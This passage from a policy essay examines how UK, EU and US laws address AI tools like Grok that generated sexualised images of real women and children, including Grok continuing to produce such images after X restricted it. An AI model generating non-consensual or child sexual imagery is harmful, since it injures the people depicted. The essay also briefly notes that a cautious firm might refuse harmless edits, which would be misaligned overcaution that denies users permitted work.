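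By October Ofcom had not reached a provisional decision. In a 14 October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had found that users who had not completed an age check could see pornography in certain circumstances. This was unrelated to the reports about Grok, and X had fixed it. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

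The European Commission opened its Grok investigation on 26 January, and Vergnolle still described it as unfinished on 3 December. The same day, the Commission published its preliminary view that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements, in a case it had opened in April 2024 (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). If the Grok case takes as long to reach that stage, X will get its preliminary findings around September 2028.

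Indonesia and Malaysia acted much faster, blocking Grok within two weeks of the surge, before X announced its broader limits. Months later SpaceX, by then xAI's parent company, told investors that inquiries over such images could lead to it losing access to markets, "which has occurred in the past", as quoted in The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). A block also takes away a service that many people use to look things up. Ofcom can ask a court for a block only in the most serious cases, partly because of the effect on free expression.

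### Where different laws place the duty

Several laws now apply to different steps between the request and the harm.

| Law | Whom it acts on | What it requires or forbids | Main gap in a case like Grok's |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban, since 2 December 2026 | Companies behind the tool | Bans AI nudification tools | Models already on people's own computers |
| Minnesota's law, since 1 August 2026 | Apps and websites | Must not let users make sexualised images of people without consent | Applies in only one American state |
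| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Grok's separate app and website |
| Ofcom's rules of 16 November 2026, if Parliament approves them | Platforms with user content | Find CSAM, ban offenders, limit children's feeds | Most images of adults |
| British criminal law, since 6 February 2026 | The person who asks | Makes it illegal to create or request such images | Police have to find the person |

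The EU's ban comes closest to the origin of the harm. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the ban also covers AI-generated CSAM and was added to the EU's AI Act by an amendment. It is easy to apply to an app that advertises undressing women, but harder to apply to a general image editor, because the same edit may be harmless if the person in the picture asked for it. A company can't always tell whether they did, so a cautious one may refuse to put any real person in a bikini.

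Elon Musk's xAI has already challenged Minnesota's law. Firms can be fined $500,000 per violation, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). On 4 September, a federal judge refused to block the law, although the US Justice Department had sided with xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

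The Digital Services Act is broader. It requires very large platforms to assess how their services could contribute to harms such as the spread of illegal content, and to take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The duty doesn't depend on a list of known technologies, so it could have covered Grok before anyone knew of this problem. But according to Vergnolle, none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely enough related to it.

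Vergnolle therefore doubts that Europe needs another ban before it has enforced its existing rules. That argument is persuasive for the pictures posted on X, but less so for the separate app and website, which AI Forensics says the Digital Services Act doesn't cover. Reuters found the chatbot still making sexualised images after X had limited the public account, so strict enforcement against the platform alone could move the problem to the website.

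Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced the British rules, which cover several layers and would apply from February 2027. The rules extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*. Large platforms would also have to look for previously unseen CSAM in public posts. All platforms with user content would have to permanently ban adults who share CSAM or groom children, and keep suspected terrorist, hate, suicide and self-harm content out of children's recommended feeds.

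Martin describes exceptions to the bans for victims and possibly for people who promptly report images they receive. Without these exceptions, a stalker could get a woman banned by sending an illegal picture to a group she belongs to. Image generators make this attack easier, because the stalker no longer has to find a real picture.

In the Grok case, the search for unseen CSAM could have caught some of the estimated 23,000 images of children, but it would not have covered the other images, which make up more than 99 per cent of CCDH's estimate. Ofcom's separate measure on adults' intimate images relies on hash matching, so the tool's refusal to generate new pictures of adults is still the most useful layer.

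### Lawful speech

Some critics object that such laws let governments influence what people may say or see. Musk accused the UK of wanting to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). This argument is very weak for sexual images of children, and British law already prohibited sharing intimate images of adults without their consent.

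The objection is stronger where the category is less clear. One request that Fontana and colleagues classed as sexualised referred to putting Donald Trump in a gothic bunny costume. Many people would call that crude satire, and cartoonists have drawn politicians in humiliating clothes for centuries. A broad ban on altered pictures of real people could catch it. The objection also applies to children's feeds, because a platform that has to hold back suspected self-harm content may hold back a charity's post about recovery. Supporters can fairly reply that the post stays online and adults can still find it, so holding it back by mistake does less damage than removing it. However, teenagers may be the people who need the post.

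Governments can also press regulators to do less. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration on the EU to scale back its enforcement. If the Commission dropped the Grok case under that pressure, a government would still be influencing what people see on X, and the women in the pictures would be worse off.

### Privacy and mistaken bans

Software that looks for previously unseen CSAM examines everybody's public posts and will sometimes flag a family's beach photographs. According to Martin, the rules don't apply where they would "materially compromise the security" of a service, and the search covers only content that users share publicly. This limits the intrusion, but abusers can avoid the new search by sharing pictures privately. That limitation is probably reasonable if it keeps private messages private, but supporters of the rules shouldn't claim that they provide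 complete coverage.

Permanent bans make errors more serious. The father in San Francisco lost his email and photographs because of Google's mistake, and a rule that requires permanent bans gives companies another reason to be strict. An appeal to a person who can review the whole case is therefore as important as the exceptions for victims.

### Costs that favour large firms

A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, reviewers and software over billions in revenue. As a hypothetical example, a compliance team costing £300,000 a year would take 15 per cent of revenue at a forum with revenue of £2 million, but 0.003 per cent at a platform with £10 billion. If small rivals can't afford to comply, users may have fewer places to go when a big platform treats them badly.

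Ofcom partly addresses the cost to smaller companies by requiring only large platforms to search for previously unseen CSAM. Free tools such as OpenAI's classifier and ROOST's Coop also reduce the cost. But according to Martin, high costs alone will not excuse a company, and Ofcom's maximum fine is larger relative to revenue for small firms. The maximum is £18 million or 10 per cent of annual revenue, whichever is greater, so the forum could in theory be fined nine times its annual revenue. Ofcom is unlikely to impose a fine that large, but lawyers for small companies will still have to mention the risk.

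Abusers can get around a size limit by moving to small services. X was a large platform with many legal duties when it failed, so regulators need to worry about more than small firms' lack of money.

### Compliance by checklist

A company can meet every formal requirement without making anyone safer. X produced its annual risk reports on schedule, but in one of them, according to Vergnolle, it called CSAM a "highly adversarial area" while rating its spread a "low risk item". The Commission similarly complains that scam advertising on Meta remained a largely unchanged risk through four annual reports.

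Ofcom's detailed rules have a different weakness. A company may do only what they list, and the list will always be older than the newest tool. Under the Online Safety Act, a company that follows the measures in Ofcom's codes counts as having met the related duties. This gives companies certainty, and a regulator can easily check whether a measure such as hash matching is running.

Defenders of these laws can reply that each approach covers some of the other's gaps. Specific rules set a minimum that firms can't argue away, and a general duty to assess risks covers products nobody has written a rule for yet. That duty only works if somebody outside the company checks the assessment. Reuters tested Grok with nine reporters and 98 prompts, Ofcom has run its own tests of X and Grok, and Fontana and colleagues call for independent audits. Outsiders need enough access to do this work, and AlgorithmWatch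 says X blocked its research on sexual images made without consent.
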